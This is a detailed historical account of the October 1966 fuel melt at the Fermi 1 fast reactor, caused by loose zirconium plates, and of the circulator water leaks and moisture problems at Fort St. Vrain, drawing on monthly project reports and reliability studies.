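Fermi 1 ran years late, which gave the research time to catch up. The committee reviewed the plant again in October 1962. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), it told the AEC that its reservations of 1955 and 1956 "have been removed by the considerable body of data" gathered since. It listed temperature and power coefficients, core distortion, Doppler effects and containment among the matters it could now judge more accurately. It also had more confidence in the calculations because they could now be checked against a fast reactor at Dounreay in Scotland, another in the Soviet Union, and two new cores in EBR-I. Argonne had fitted the first of those cores in 1957, with spacers to hold the fuel rigid.

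The evidence on containment was less direct, since nobody had melted a large fast core as a test. Argonne melted fuel samples in TREAT, a test reactor in Idaho, to learn how they behaved. The committee also had studies by the Naval Ordnance Laboratory, including one on whether the heavy rotating plug above the reactor might jump.

The committee recommended a licence to operate at only 1 megawatt of heat, though PRDC was aiming for 200. PRDC could wait to install some safety equipment that would be necessary or useful at high power, such as instruments to detect fission products in the sodium. Supporters of staged licensing had said it would work this way.

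In 1956, however, the committee had also asked for operating experience from EBR-II before Fermi 1 started. Fermi 1 first went critical in August 1963, but EBR-II had run at or near its rated power only since 1964, according to a later committee letter. The delay probably did little harm, because PRDC did not take Fermi 1 to high power until 1966. It is hard to tell from this record whether the money already spent made the committee or the AEC more lenient. Neither ever had to reject a finished Fermi 1 with a serious known problem, which is the case Douglas was worried about.

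In October 1966, a loose zirconium plate blocked the coolant to two subassemblies and caused fuel to melt. The committee had not listed this fault among its worries. Douglas brought up the accident in 1974, in *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, and quoted his old dissent beside it. The accident is weak support for his position, because settling every question on the committee's list before construction would not have led the AEC to ask about the plate.

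The accident fits Brooks's argument much better, because the plate was the sort of trivial detail he had in mind. But a prototype would have exposed the fault only if it had the same plates, which the designers added in 1959, three years after he wrote.

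## Fermi 1: the fuel melt of 5 October 1966

### A lining for molten fuel

PRDC's designers added the zirconium plates to make a core meltdown less dangerous. Sodium entered the bottom of the reactor vessel through three pipes and filled a chamber called the inlet plenum, where a cone-shaped flow guide helped direct it upwards. It then rose through holes in two support plates and into the nozzles at the bottom of the subassemblies.

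The cone was also meant to spread out the fuel if the core melted. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that somebody pointed out late in the design that molten fuel might run down onto the metal panels in the plenum and collect there in a critical mass. The safeguards committee had raised much the same danger in 1956. The designers lined the cone's six sloping faces with zirconium, which has a higher melting point than stainless steel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. Touran dates the zirconium plates to 1959 and says they were a precaution against a broken vessel or a complete loss of coolant.

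The plates were flimsy. *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1968), one of the project's monthly reports, describes them as triangles of zirconium 0.040 inches (about 1 mm) thick. Three zirconium screws held each one to the cone, one at the top and one at each bottom corner. All the sodium entering the core first flowed past them.

### What a blocked inlet does

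A subassembly in steady operation gives all its heat to the sodium passing through it. If it produces power *P*, and sodium of specific heat *c* flows through it at *w* kilograms per second, the sodium's temperature rises by *P*/(*wc*), so halving the flow doubles the rise.

The table gives a worked example of this for a reactor at low power. It starts from round numbers chosen for illustration, with sodium entering at 290°C and normally leaving 25°C hotter.

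| Flow, as a share of normal | Temperature rise | Outlet temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25°C | 315°C |
| 50% | 50°C | 340°C |
| 10% | 250°C | 540°C |
| 5% | 500°C | 790°C |
| 3% | 833°C | sodium boils first, at about 880°C |

At low power, a subassembly can lose half its coolant flow and its outlet will be only 25°C hotter than usual. On these figures, the sodium boils once the flow drops below about 4 per cent of normal, and doubling the assumed temperature rise raises that threshold only to about 8 per cent. Sodium vapour removes much less heat than the liquid, so the fuel then heats up quickly and melts. This calculation leaves out heat leaking sideways into neighbouring subassemblies, which would delay boiling a little.

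Touran gives the blockage at Fermi 1 as 97 per cent. The monthly reports support the general conclusion that the inlets were blocked badly enough to melt fuel. The heat balance suggests that a figure well above 90 per cent is about right for the reactor's power at the time.

### The readings in June and August

PRDC received its licence for 200 megawatts of heat in December 1965 and raised the power in steps. The reactor reached 20 megawatts in January 1966, 67 on 1 April and 100 on 8 July.

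In June, the sodium leaving one subassembly was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than that leaving others, according to Lochbaum. During a 60-hour run at 100 megawatts from 5 to 7 August, some outlet temperatures were 40 to 47 per cent high. These percentages presumably refer to the rise in temperature through the core, since a percentage of the temperature itself would depend on the scale used. If so, and if the subassemblies were producing their expected power, they had lost about a fifth of their sodium flow in June and about 30 per cent in August.

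The staff shut the reactor down after the August run and moved four of the hot subassemblies to other positions. Lochbaum says they wanted to know whether the problem was in the fuel or in the thermocouples, the sensors that measured the outlet temperatures. Touran says they suspected a flow blockage. The two accounts are compatible, because a subassembly clogged on the inside would count as faulty fuel.

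However, the test could have made a real blockage look like a faulty thermocouple. If the high reading followed a subassembly to its new position, the subassembly was the cause. If the reading stayed where it was, the obvious explanation was a faulty thermocouple above that position, but something blocking the inlet from below would have had the same effect.

Lochbaum harshly criticises the Fermi staff for not recognising the pattern from an earlier accident. In 1959 the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California had partly melted after similar warnings, which its staff had also blamed on their instruments. The Fermi staff did stop and investigate, but they then raised the power again without having explained the readings.

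The blockage in August seems to have been less severe than the one that melted the fuel. At 100 megawatts, losing 30 per cent of the flow overheated the sodium but left it far from boiling. At October's much lower power, the same loss would have been almost harmless, provided the pumps were running as before. The obstruction must have become much worse in between, perhaps because a loose plate shifted when the pumps stopped and started.

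### The afternoon of 5 October

The operators restarted the reactor on 4 October and raised the power slowly. By mid-afternoon the next day it had reached 31 megawatts of heat, according to Tashimo (1970), *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi*. That is about 15 per cent of the licensed 200 megawatts, which agrees with Lochbaum. Touran's "about 30% full power" may come from mistaking the megawatts for a percentage. The plant had never gone above 100 megawatts, although Michigan News Source writes that it had been operating at full power for less than a year.

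The operators noticed that several subassemblies again had unusually hot outlets and that the control rods were further out of the core than they should have been at 31 megawatts. The rods were making up for reactivity lost when fuel melted and ran down out of the core, where it contributed less to the chain reaction. Nobody knew at the time that fuel had melted, and no record shows exactly when the melting began.

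At 3:09 p.m. radiation monitors in the building's exhaust ducts sounded an alarm and automatically closed the dampers, sealing the ducts off from the outside air. Monitors in four other parts of the plant were also reading high, so this time the readings were hard to blame on a single instrument. The operators shut the reactor down by hand. Tashimo calls the shutdown orderly and says a detector had picked up a small amount of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split nuclei.

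According to Michigan News Source, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, says that no elevated radiation escaped from the plant and that nobody was hurt. Contamination was still present inside the plant in March 1968, when workers cut into a sodium pipe and found radioactive caesium and strontium on its inner surface. Krypton was the main radioactive gas above the sodium. The amounts were small, and no worker near the open pipe received more than 0.01 milliroentgen in an eight-hour period.

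### What had melted

The project sent seven subassemblies to the Battelle Memorial Institute in Columbus, Ohio, which had a shielded laboratory for handling radioactive fuel. Costello summarised the findings in the November 1967 report. Fuel had melted in only two of the subassemblies, M-098 and M-127, where it had slumped as far as eight inches below the bottom of the core and burned through the casings.

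The two neighbouring subassemblies, M-122 and M-140, had also overheated. All four casings had bowed by between 0.2 and 1.1 inches. What looked like once-molten fuel was stuck to their sides but had not reached the outer faces of the group of four. None had lost noticeable weight, so little or no fuel had escaped.

The reactor had lost 22 cents of reactivity that day. A cent is one hundredth of the delayed-neutron share, so 22 cents is about 0.15 per cent. Costello calculated that the downward movement of the molten fuel explained about half the loss.

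Battelle found nothing clogging the inside of any subassembly, and the inlet nozzles were in good condition. Yet the two melted subassemblies had clearly been short of coolant, which suggested that something beneath them had blocked the flow.

### Finding the object

Investigators took eleven months to find the object. Meanwhile, they had to consider whether dirt in the sodium had clogged the fuel, and for a while the evidence seemed to support this. Battelle opened another subassembly, M-091, in the spring of 1967 and found deposits around its fuel pins. McCarthy (1967) explained in the monthly report for May that the laboratory had probably caused most of these deposits itself. A supplier had put liquid nitrogen into the wrong tanks, the shielded cell had lost its protective atmosphere overnight, and oxygen had reacted with sodium still on the fuel. The project reviewed the purity of its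 sodium and judged that impurities were unlikely to have caused the accident.

On 11 September 1967, engineers looking down from above the reactor through a borescope, a long viewing tube, saw a piece of crumpled metal in the inlet plenum. They called the borescope the Sunscope because it belonged to the Sun Oil Company. Every tool had to reach the plenum through holes less than two inches wide in the support plates. The lamps lasted about two hours at the brightness needed for photographs.

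In November the engineers turned the object over with a chain and photographed it from directly above. The pictures showed a pie-shaped outline and a broad flat surface. A magnet seemed to attract it slightly, which was misleading because the object proved to be zirconium. After a tool for punching out a sample failed repeatedly, the engineers tried a cutter modelled on one from a hardware store, and in December it cut a small piece from the edge.

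They tentatively identified the object as one of the six plates in late January 1968, more than four months after it came into view. This sequence of events does not establish whether the plant's drawings showed the plates. Engineers with a drawing of the plates might have recognised one sooner, but this one was badly crumpled.

Costello described the plate's removal in the report for March 1968. A crew cut a hole six inches by seven in one of the sodium inlet pipes, about 35 feet from the plenum, and worked through a glove box filled with inert gas. They pushed a flexible duct with a gripper down the pipe, while a second tool, lowered through the core, held the plate up to it. On the first attempt, the plate slipped out of the gripper. On the second, it was too wide for the duct, which twisted and threw it across the plenum, out of reach of the tools. The crew welded a five-inch rod to an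 old lamp to push the plate as well as light it. The lamp failed just before they used it, so they knocked the plate back without being able to see it, using the rod like a hockey stick. They got the plate out on 22 March, after fitting a wider gripper with prongs.

The holes in the plate suggested that something had wrenched it off its screws, which were still in the cone. Faint circular marks on both sides were consistent with sodium having hammered it against the holes in the lower support plate. A sample bent through about 130 degrees before it cracked, so the metal had not become extremely brittle. All this fits the Union of Concerned Scientists' explanation that the pressure of the flowing sodium broke the plates away from their screws.

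To see whether such a plate could restrict coolant flow to the fuel, engineers built a test loop and held the recovered plate against the underside of a dummy support plate. Costello's April report said the results "reasonably confirmed" that the recovered plate could have blocked enough flow to M-127 and M-098 to melt them.

### A second loose plate

In April the engineers photographed the inside of the vessel and found no other foreign objects of concern, although they still could not see two faces of the cone. One of the visible plates was missing a screw, so the project decided to remove all five remaining plates.

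In November 1968 the crew drained the vessel again and found another face with its plate missing. The plate was pressed against the underside of the lower support plate and fell when somebody touched it with viewing equipment. Costello (1969) reported that the fallen plate was bent like the first but had a larger flat area, so he thought it more likely than the first to have blocked the flow on 5 October 1966.

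So two of the six plates came loose, as Lochbaum correctly says, though Touran mentions only one. It is less certain that both were loose at the time of the accident, because Costello did not know when the second plate had come off. It might have been hidden in one of the inlet pipes during the earlier inspection, or still attached to the cone. The project had refilled the vessel with sodium in June 1968, so the plate could have broken away well after the melt. Its tip was also bent the wrong way for the simplest explanation, in which the sodium tears the bottom screws loose and folds the plate back over the top screw. The first plate may still have caused the accident, and the flow tests support this explanation.

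### Repair, restart and closure

The engineers considered nailing the remaining plates in place with a powder-charged gun, then chose to remove them. They tried chiselling off the screw heads, which took a blow of about 100 foot-pounds, and melting the heads with an electric arc of 1,500 to 2,000 amps lasting a third of a second. They used the arc in the reactor, and a prying tool then freed the plates easily. Lochbaum says the workers also removed the flow guides, but the monthly reports describe removing only the plates from the cone.

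By the end of March 1969 the crew had welded the pipe shut and refilled the system with sodium (Mueller 1969). New faults kept appearing during the work. One of the three main sodium pumps developed so much resistance that nobody could turn it by hand. When the crew tried to move a safety rod, its guide tube seemed to lift out of the support plate too, and they had to put both back. These faults had nothing to do with the melt, but the plant had so little operating experience that many other things could still go wrong.

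To prevent another melt, the project fitted flow guards to the inlets of all subassemblies in the high-pressure part of the core, making it harder for a loose object to cut off their coolant. To help plant staff notice a blockage sooner, a new monitor checked the sodium for delayed neutrons, which fission products from damaged fuel give off, and a computer in the control room was to watch for malfunctions while the reactor ran. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) that the guards made the plant safer. It recommended letting the reactor run again at up to 200 megawatts for a demonstration of about six months, but wanted a more general review before any long operation with a different fuel.

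The reactor restarted in July 1970, nearly four years after the accident. It ran until 1972, when its core was nearing the end of its useful life. PRDC wanted to replace the metal fuel with oxide and run a six-year programme, but it could not raise all the money. In November 1972 its executive committee decided to close the plant.

### How close it came to disaster

John G. Fuller's book *We Almost Lost Detroit* made the accident famous in 1975. *October 5, 2016* (2016), an anniversary article by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, still calls it a near-catastrophe. In April 1979 Weston Vivian, of the University of Michigan, wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the book and about leaflets from local anti-nuclear groups. By his summary, these claimed that the accident had created an extremely hazardous condition for many months, with a possibility of meltdown. He asked whether insiders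 had written a report that described the events without evasion.

The Commission's reply listed four documents from the AEC's files. One was a preliminary report on the fuel damage, attached to correspondence of 21 November 1966 that included a letter to Senator Hart. The AEC had therefore told people outside its staff about the damage within seven weeks of the melt, whereas it had kept the EBR-I melt from the public for months.

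The claim about a long period of danger to Detroit depends on whether the melted uranium could still have collected in a compact mass, gone critical again and released enough energy to break the containment building. This was a serious possibility in principle, and PRDC's designers had added the plates because of it.

Fuller has a point about how little anyone knew. Battelle did not begin examining the two melted subassemblies until July 1967, nine months after the accident. Until then the staff had to handle the core without being sure how much fuel had moved or where it had gone. McCarthy's report describes equipment for weighing each subassembly as it came out, because a light one would probably have lost fuel.

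The findings support a much less alarming account of the accident. The molten fuel came from two subassemblies and stayed almost entirely within them. Reactivity fell as the fuel moved, whereas it would have risen if the fuel had gathered into a more reactive shape. There was no sign that a large pool had formed under the core. The damage was limited, although the staff did not know its extent for many months. As Vivian reports his case, Fuller treats that uncertainty as though it were the danger.

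These findings came from the project's own contractors, who had an interest in a mild assessment. But they also reported failed tools, an embarrassing second plate and a reactivity loss they could only half explain, so it is hard to believe they were hiding a larger melt. The safeguards committee also reviewed the accident before supporting the restart.

A better argument for Fuller is that a slightly different accident could have been much worse. When the crew found the second plate, it lay fully under four of the support-plate holes and partly under eight more. If it had sealed all twelve, far more fuel might have melted. The reactor was also running at only 31 megawatts. At 200 megawatts, with the same pumping rate and the round figures used earlier, sodium would boil once a subassembly had lost about three quarters of its flow, instead of 96 per cent. But a partial blockage at that power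 would also have produced a much larger temperature signal, and the operators might have reacted earlier.

A larger melt would not necessarily have led to a second chain reaction, because the fuel would still have had to come together quickly in a dense shape. The melted fuel in EBR-I had not done so, but EBR-I's core was too small to be a reliable guide, so the chance was hard to estimate. A larger melt was quite plausible, but for Detroit to be lost, the fuel would also have had to collect and release a powerful burst of energy, and the containment building would have had to fail. The accident produced no evidence of any of these further steps.

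## Fort St. Vrain: the helium circulators and how water entered the reactor

Fort St. Vrain's four helium circulators ran for a combined total of about 250,000 hours. Brey (1988) judged them mechanically sound in *Fort St. Vrain circulator operating experience*, a paper from the plant's owner. The pumps, valves and controls that supplied them with water and helium were much less reliable, and their failures let water into the reactor.

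### What changed after Peach Bottom

General Atomic, a San Diego company, designed both Fort St. Vrain and the smaller Peach Bottom Unit 1. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Fort St. Vrain in Pictures*, Public Service Company of Colorado's final go-ahead for Fort St. Vrain depended on a nine-month review, begun in June 1967, of Peach Bottom at full power.

That review applied to only part of the new design. Electrical output rose from 40 megawatts to 330. Copinger and Moses (2003), in *Fort Saint Vrain Gas Cooled Reactor Operational Experience*, list three other main differences. The new plant had a reactor vessel of prestressed concrete instead of steel, hexagonal graphite fuel blocks instead of long cylindrical elements, and a new kind of circulator. Peach Bottom's circulators had electric motors and oil-lubricated bearings, and some of the oil got into the coolant with little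 effect on the plant. Fort St. Vrain's had steam turbines and water-lubricated bearings. The Colorado company could therefore learn nothing from Peach Bottom's good results about these circulators, which would cause it the most trouble.

The concrete vessel held the whole helium circuit. Helium at about 700 pounds per square inch (psi) flowed down through the core and left it at roughly 775°C. It then passed through twelve steam generator modules to the circulators at the bottom, which sent it back up at about 405°C. After driving the high-pressure turbine, the steam took an unusual route. It went back to the reactor to spin the circulators, then through the steam generators again for reheating, and then to the remaining turbines.

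At full steam flow each circulator developed 5,500 horsepower at 9,550 revolutions a minute. Its shaft also carried a Pelton wheel, a water turbine with buckets around the rim that catch a jet. Operators could drive the wheel with feedwater, condensate or water from the fire mains, so they could keep cooling the core in an emergency when there was no steam. But the design meant that each spinning shaft had dry helium at one end and steam and water at the other.

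### A seal that depended on 3 psi

A tight gasket can't seal a shaft turning at that speed, so General Atomic used labyrinth seals, rings of fine teeth that come close to the shaft without touching it. A labyrinth seal always leaks, so the designers had to control the direction of the leak. They fed clean helium, called buffer helium, into the upper seal at a slightly higher pressure than on either side. Half leaked up into the reactor, where it did no harm, and the rest leaked down, met the water seeping up from the bearings and left with it through a drain.

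The design figures come from *HTGR Plant Availability and Reliability Evaluations* (Cadwallader, Hannaman and colleagues, 1976), a General Atomic study of high-temperature gas-cooled reactors (HTGRs). Pressures are absolute.

| Place | Pressure | Flow per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing water supply | 1,320 psi | 170 gallons in |
| Main water drain | 697 psi | 166 gallons out |
| Buffer helium supply | 687 psi | 7.4 cubic feet in |
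| Reactor side of the seal | 686 psi | 3.7 cubic feet of helium into the reactor |
| Helium and water drain | 684 psi | 3.7 cubic feet of helium and 1 gallon of water out |

The buffer helium was only 3 psi above the drain pressure, and the reactor was only 2 psi above the drain pressure. Both margins were less than 0.5 per cent of the pressures themselves. If a drain valve stuck partly shut and the drain pressure rose by 5 psi, to 689 psi, it would exceed the pressure of both the buffer helium and the reactor. The flow would then reverse, and water would climb the shaft into the vessel.

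Losing the buffer helium was also dangerous, because then only the 2 psi difference between the reactor and the drain kept the water out of the reactor. Helium in a closed vessel loses that much pressure if it cools by about 2°C. Reactor pressure ranged from atmospheric when the plant was shut down to about 700 psi at power, and the buffer supply and drains had to adjust to it throughout that range.

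When a circulator stopped, a brake held the shaft and a shutdown seal closed the gap. Helium pressure in a small bellows pushed the seal into place. If the bellows burst or someone released the pressure, the bearing water could get past the seal unless the buffer helium was still flowing.

To guard against a reversal, the designers included instruments that measured the pressure difference across the seal. If it went negative, an automatic trip stopped the circulator and shut off its bearing water. Alarms also warned of lost helium flow and of a high water level in the tank that separated water from the returning helium. But the trip was disabled if the circulators in the plant's other cooling loop were already off, presumably to keep it from stopping all the core's cooling at once.

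Water could enter the reactor much faster than the plant could remove it. Cadwallader and colleagues assumed that a leak admitted 3 gallons a minute, while the plant could remove only about 3 gallons an hour, so a one-minute leak took about an hour to clean up. The vessel had no drain at its base, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Summary of Planned Implementation for the HTGR Lessons Learned* (2011). Water also soaked into the fibrous insulation along the vessel's cooled steel liner and came out slowly.

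### Damage before there was any fuel

General Atomic tested the circulators at Valmont, another of the Colorado company's power stations. Early in 1970, a piece of locking wire broke loose, travelled through the bearing water and scored the main thrust bearing. The engineers put a cap over the wired bolts. Builders had essentially finished Fort St. Vrain by August 1971, on the original schedule.

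In April 1972 the crew had difficulty turning any of the circulators. The bearing-water filters had burst and clogged the strainers, which then burst too and let through dirt resembling iron oxide. One circulator had to be turned by hand, which took about 100 foot-pounds of torque.

That summer the engineers tried to run the whole helium circuit hot without fuel. They fitted oversized Pelton wheels that delivered 2,500 horsepower to each circulator, enough to heat the helium to about 330°C by compressing it. On 31 July one circulator began to wobble, and the crew later shut it down. When another wobbled on 12 August, they stopped the test. Cavitation, the collapse of vapour bubbles in the water jets, had eroded the wheels' buckets, and repeated loading had cracked the buckets' roots. General Atomic raised the pressure around the wheels, cooled the water and reshaped the nozzles to suppress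 the bubbles. By May 1973 the circulators were back in place, and the test then succeeded.

The smaller Pelton wheels meant for normal service later developed hairline cracks as well. General Atomic replaced them with wheels of a stronger alloy and limited their speed to 8,000 revolutions a minute. Cadwell, McEachern and colleagues (1975), in *Operational Testing Highlights of Fort St. Vrain*, blamed the Valmont test station for cracks in the coupling beside the wheel. Steam there had reached the speed of sound and produced intense pressure waves, which they said could not happen in the plant.

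New federal rules on earthquakes and on separating electrical cables added to the delays from the circulators by forcing changes in a crowded building. Other plants were late too. Of the nineteen that received construction permits in 1968, six had not reached commercial operation by September 1975.

The nuclear side went much better. The reactor first went critical on 31 January 1974, and its reactivity was within 0.003 of the prediction. When the physicists recalculated using the core as built, the difference fell to 0.001. *Physics testing at Fort St. Vrain*, a later review of the first three fuel cycles, also assessed the calculations favourably.

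### The first leaks

Water began entering the reactor while the crew was still adjusting the circulators' supply systems. A May 1973 incident report describes leaks caused by the loss of normal pressures at the seal. The automatic trip had sometimes worked and interrupted the tests, but water had also collected in the lines to the pressure sensors and was causing false leak signals. The staff disabled the trip and disregarded the signals, and the conditions for a real leak then arose more than once.

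Cadwallader and colleagues describe two more leaks without dating them. In one, the valve controlling the buffer helium failed open, and then a controller on circulator C failed and closed its drain valve. Pressure in the drain rose to about 57 psi above the reactor's, far more than the seal could hold back. The trip did not activate because the other loop's circulators were off. The operators had several indications of a leak, but they tried to fix the fault quickly instead of stopping the machine, and delayed the shutdown much longer than their procedures allowed.

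The other undated leak came from the Pelton wheel's water supply on a stopped circulator. Water passed through a leaking shutoff valve, and the drain below the wheel was closed. The instruments showed a reversed pressure difference, but the operators did not respond properly, and a large quantity of water entered the vessel. The plant later added interlocks to the drain valve and installed a water-level alarm.

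In August 1974, with the reactor shut down, someone in the control room removed a module of the plant protection system for inspection, which released the shutdown seals. Bearing water ran into the vessel through an idle circulator, and the circulators still running spread damp helium through the core. Rust formed on the valves that controlled the flow of helium to the fuel. The crew had to remove, clean and test all the control rod drives, and did not have them back in place until November.

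The first sign of the January 1975 leak was that the cold reactor went critical with its control rods in an unexpected position. This position changed again when the operators started two circulators. The graphite was absorbing water that had leaked past the bearings of idle circulators. As at SL-1, nobody could see the change inside the core, but it could be detected from the rod positions. To dry the insulation, the crew pumped the vessel down to about a hundredth of atmospheric pressure. During this period a faulty pressure regulator released backup neutron absorber into one region of the core, and the crew removed it with a vacuum cleaner.

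Cadwell's and Cadwallader's accounts differ too much to give a firm total, but there were at least four episodes in about three years. Most involved a machine that was idle or still being tested. Human decisions made nearly all of them worse, though the seal also left very little room for error.

### Slow drying and a moving core

The plant did not get beyond 2 per cent power until July 1976. Hot graphite reacts with water, so once the helium leaving the core reached about 650°C, operators had to keep the combined level of water, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide below 10 parts per million. *Primary Coolant Chemistry of the Peach Bottom and Fort St. Vrain* (Burnette and Baldwin, 1980) reports that at 11 per cent power, water in the helium fell from 50 to 25 parts per million over four days. When the operators raised power to 21 per cent, the water level rose to 180 parts per million because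 the hotter insulation and graphite gave off more water. The operators had to raise the power in steps and wait at each one. The plant reached 28 per cent around the end of 1976 and 50 per cent in October 1977.

A new problem appeared on 31 October 1977, when the temperature of the helium leaving different parts of the core began to swing up and down without any command from the operators. *Fluctuation Events of November 4 and December 12, 1978*, an evaluation of two later episodes, lists thirty such events in just over thirteen months.

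The core consisted of 247 columns of graphite blocks, grouped into 37 regions. A valve at the top of each region controlled its share of the helium, but some helium flowed through the narrow gaps between columns. Engineers suspected that the columns were shifting slightly, opening and closing the gaps and redirecting the flow. For a time they also thought that cool helium might be leaking onto the thermocouples and causing false readings. The Fermi staff had had similar doubts about their instruments. The episode of 4 November 1978 convinced the Fort St. Vrain engineers that at least some of the temperature swings were real.

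That night the staff were looking for the conditions that set off the fluctuations. They raised the power to 42 per cent, which produced no lasting swings, and then to 47 per cent, after which swings began at 3:45 a.m. Half an hour later the steam from one module was cooling by 67°C while the steam from others was getting hotter. The staff cut the power to 33 per cent, and by 5:25 the swings had stopped. The swings came back when the power returned to 40 per cent. They continued while the operators held the regulating control rod still for half an hour, which counts against the idea that the rod's automatic control was driving them.

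Steam temperature swings during the episode exceeded the test limit of 33°C, so the staff suspended the programme. The evaluation found no danger to the plant. It proposed keeping 33°C as a working limit but raising to 83°C the limit that would halt testing and require a report. This may have been reasonable, but the operators still could not fully predict the core's behaviour. On 12 December a milder fluctuation began at 67 per cent power, below the threshold found in earlier tests, and they had to lower the threshold.

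General Atomic's engineers and the plant's staff cured the fluctuations by fitting region constraint devices, locks at the top of the core that restrained its movement. In November 1981 the plant ran briefly at 100 per cent power and passed its tests for fluctuations, according to *The Analysis and Evaluation of Recent Operational Experience* (Moses and Lanning, 1985).

By then the plant had been in commercial operation for more than two years. Its owner had declared it commercial on 1 July 1979, almost eight years after construction was essentially complete and five and a half years after the reactor first went critical.

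### What General Atomic thought it could have foreseen

In 1976, when the plant was barely past its low-power tests, General Atomic used federal funding to study whether a careful reliability analysis would have revealed the circulator problems in advance. Cadwallader and colleagues wanted to save money as much as to improve safety, since each day of lost operation cost about $100,000.

The analysts used two standard methods. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through a machine part by part and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In a fault tree, they start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For parts that had already given trouble, the analysts used the drawings issued before the trouble occurred.

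The fault tree for a water leak had two main branches, and a leak required both. First, the flow through the seal had to reverse, either because water was reaching an idle circulator whose drains were closed or because something obstructed the drain of a running one. Second, both the automatic system and the operators, who had alarms to warn them, had to fail to shut off the water in time.

The analysts then estimated what leaks would cost. They assumed that 0.12 leaks a year would occur while the plant was shut down and that the automatic trip would fail to stop one in ten, in which case the outcome would depend on the operators.

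| Time before operators stop the leak | Chance | Water let in | Time to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a minute | 50% | 1.5 gallons | About half an hour | $2,000 |
| 50 minutes | 16% | 150 gallons | 50 hours | $200,000 |
| 350 minutes | 28% | 1,050 gallons | 350 hours | $1.4 million |
| 1,000 minutes | 6% | 3,000 gallons | 1,000 hours | $4 million |

A leak that the trip misses would cost about $665,000 on average, weighting each possible cost by its probability. Multiplying that by 0.12 and then by 0.1 gives $8,000 a year. On these figures, the best remedy was to discuss water leaks in training for operators and maintenance workers, at about $2,000 a year. A redundant seal would have cut the number of leaks tenfold, but installing it would have cost more than $4 million in lost operation alone. The analysts thought it might be worth the cost in a future design.

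They also went through the actual failures one at a time and judged whether their method would have prevented each.

| Failure | Would prior analysis have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Loose locking wire, 1970 | Yes |
| Burst filters and dirty bearings, 1972 | Yes |
| Damaged Pelton wheels, from 1972 | Probably |
| Leaks while adjusting the supply systems, reported 1973 | In part, through tighter test procedures |
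| Leak through circulator C | No, except perhaps through better training |
| Leak from the Pelton wheel's supply | Probably |
| Shutdown seal bellows burst by excess pressure, 1974 | It would have found the possible causes, but the actual cause was uncertain |
| Dirt on a shutdown seal, 1975 | Yes |
| Valve blown apart in a pressure test after faulty reassembly, 1975 | Unlikely |
| Another burst bellows, 1976 | Only if an unforeseen environment had caused it |

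In the entry for the 1973 leaks, Cadwallader and colleagues thought a fault tree would have warned the people writing the test procedures about the danger of reversed flow. But they considered it unlikely that an analyst would have given much weight to the chance of the staff disabling the trip. The staff's choice is understandable in hindsight, because false signals kept interrupting their work. With the trip disabled, the outcome of every leak depends on the operators, and the expected loss rises from $8,000 to $80,000 a year.

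The analysts said they would have rated the leak through circulator C a small risk because there were so many alarms. An operator who misses each of three alarms one time in ten will miss all three only one time in a thousand, if the misses are independent. But an operator who has noticed the alarms and is busy trying to save the machine may fail to act on any of them. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards that look independent.

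To cover smaller faults, the analysts drew a random sample of 50 trouble reports from tests of the circulators' supply systems. Twelve concerned design or procedures, and the analysts judged that closer design reviews would have detected eleven. Nine concerned installation, and they judged that better quality checks on site would have detected eight. They reported these results as 86 and 82 per cent. The lower 90 per cent confidence limits were 68 and 57 per cent. The raw fractions are 92 and 89 per cent, but the published figures match a standard correction for small samples, which adds one success and one failure before dividing (12/14 and 9/11).

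Those limits understate the uncertainty, because they allow for the small number of reports but not for errors in the judgments, which General Atomic's own analysts made when they already knew what had gone wrong. The reports often contained little information, and the two groups account for only 21 of the 50. Anyone who detected a fault would also have had to persuade a manager to spend money on it. Cadwallader and colleagues admitted that hindsight bias was unavoidable, but still concluded that two engineers working for five years could probably have avoided nearly all the major circulator problems. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that the method would have rated about a quarter of the sample problems too minor to act on.

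The plant's later operation was a fairer test of the analysts' estimate, because they could not have known the results when they made it. They had assumed one leak in ten years of operation at power. Copinger and Moses record at least five moisture intrusions that accompanied circulator trips between 1984 and 1988. If the assumed rate applied to each circulator, the four together should have had about two leaks in five years at power, and fewer in this period because the plant was shut down for much of it.

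The study had also blamed the leaks mainly on mistakes in maintenance and operation, which is why training looked like such good value. Moses and Lanning instead attributed the later leaks mainly to the timing of the bearings' emergency water supply. When a circulator tripped, tanks of pressurised water discharged into its bearings to protect them while the shaft slowed down. Electrical disturbances often set off this discharge. In February 1982 the owner split the buffer helium supply into two separate systems so that one upset would not trip several circulators, but the leaks remained as frequent and severe as before. Better-trained operators could have limited some of these leaks, but training could not change how the emergency supply worked.

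Cadwallader and colleagues also estimated the cost of a leak only from the time needed to dry the reactor. They left out the cost of corrosion, although the crew had spent months cleaning rust from the control rod drives after the leak of August 1974. In June 1984, after another leak, six pairs of control rods failed to drop when the reactor scrammed.

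## Fort St. Vrain: how moisture degraded the shutdown systems

Moses and Lanning observed that before 1984, concerns about water at Fort St. Vrain were almost entirely about the graphite, which corrodes when hot and wet. But moist helium also reached both the winches that held up the control rods and the hoppers of the reserve shutdown system, which stored boron-bearing balls that operators could drop into the core if the rods failed.

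### Where the water went

Moisture came from the graphite in a new core as well as from the circulator seals. According to Copinger and Moses, this graphite held tons of water, which operators had to bake out during start-up. The graphite and insulation also soaked up leaked water and released it when heated, so a leak could raise the moisture level long after it ended.

At power, the plant removed water by passing some of the helium through a purification train. A chiller condensed most of the water, and a trap cooled with liquid nitrogen then caught krypton, a radioactive gas. If too much water got past the chiller, it froze in the trap and blocked the train.

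A blockage also meant that operators could no longer lower the reactor's pressure by drawing helium off through the train. The train supplied each control rod drive with about 5 pounds of clean helium an hour to keep out moist helium from the core, and a blockage interrupted that flow too.

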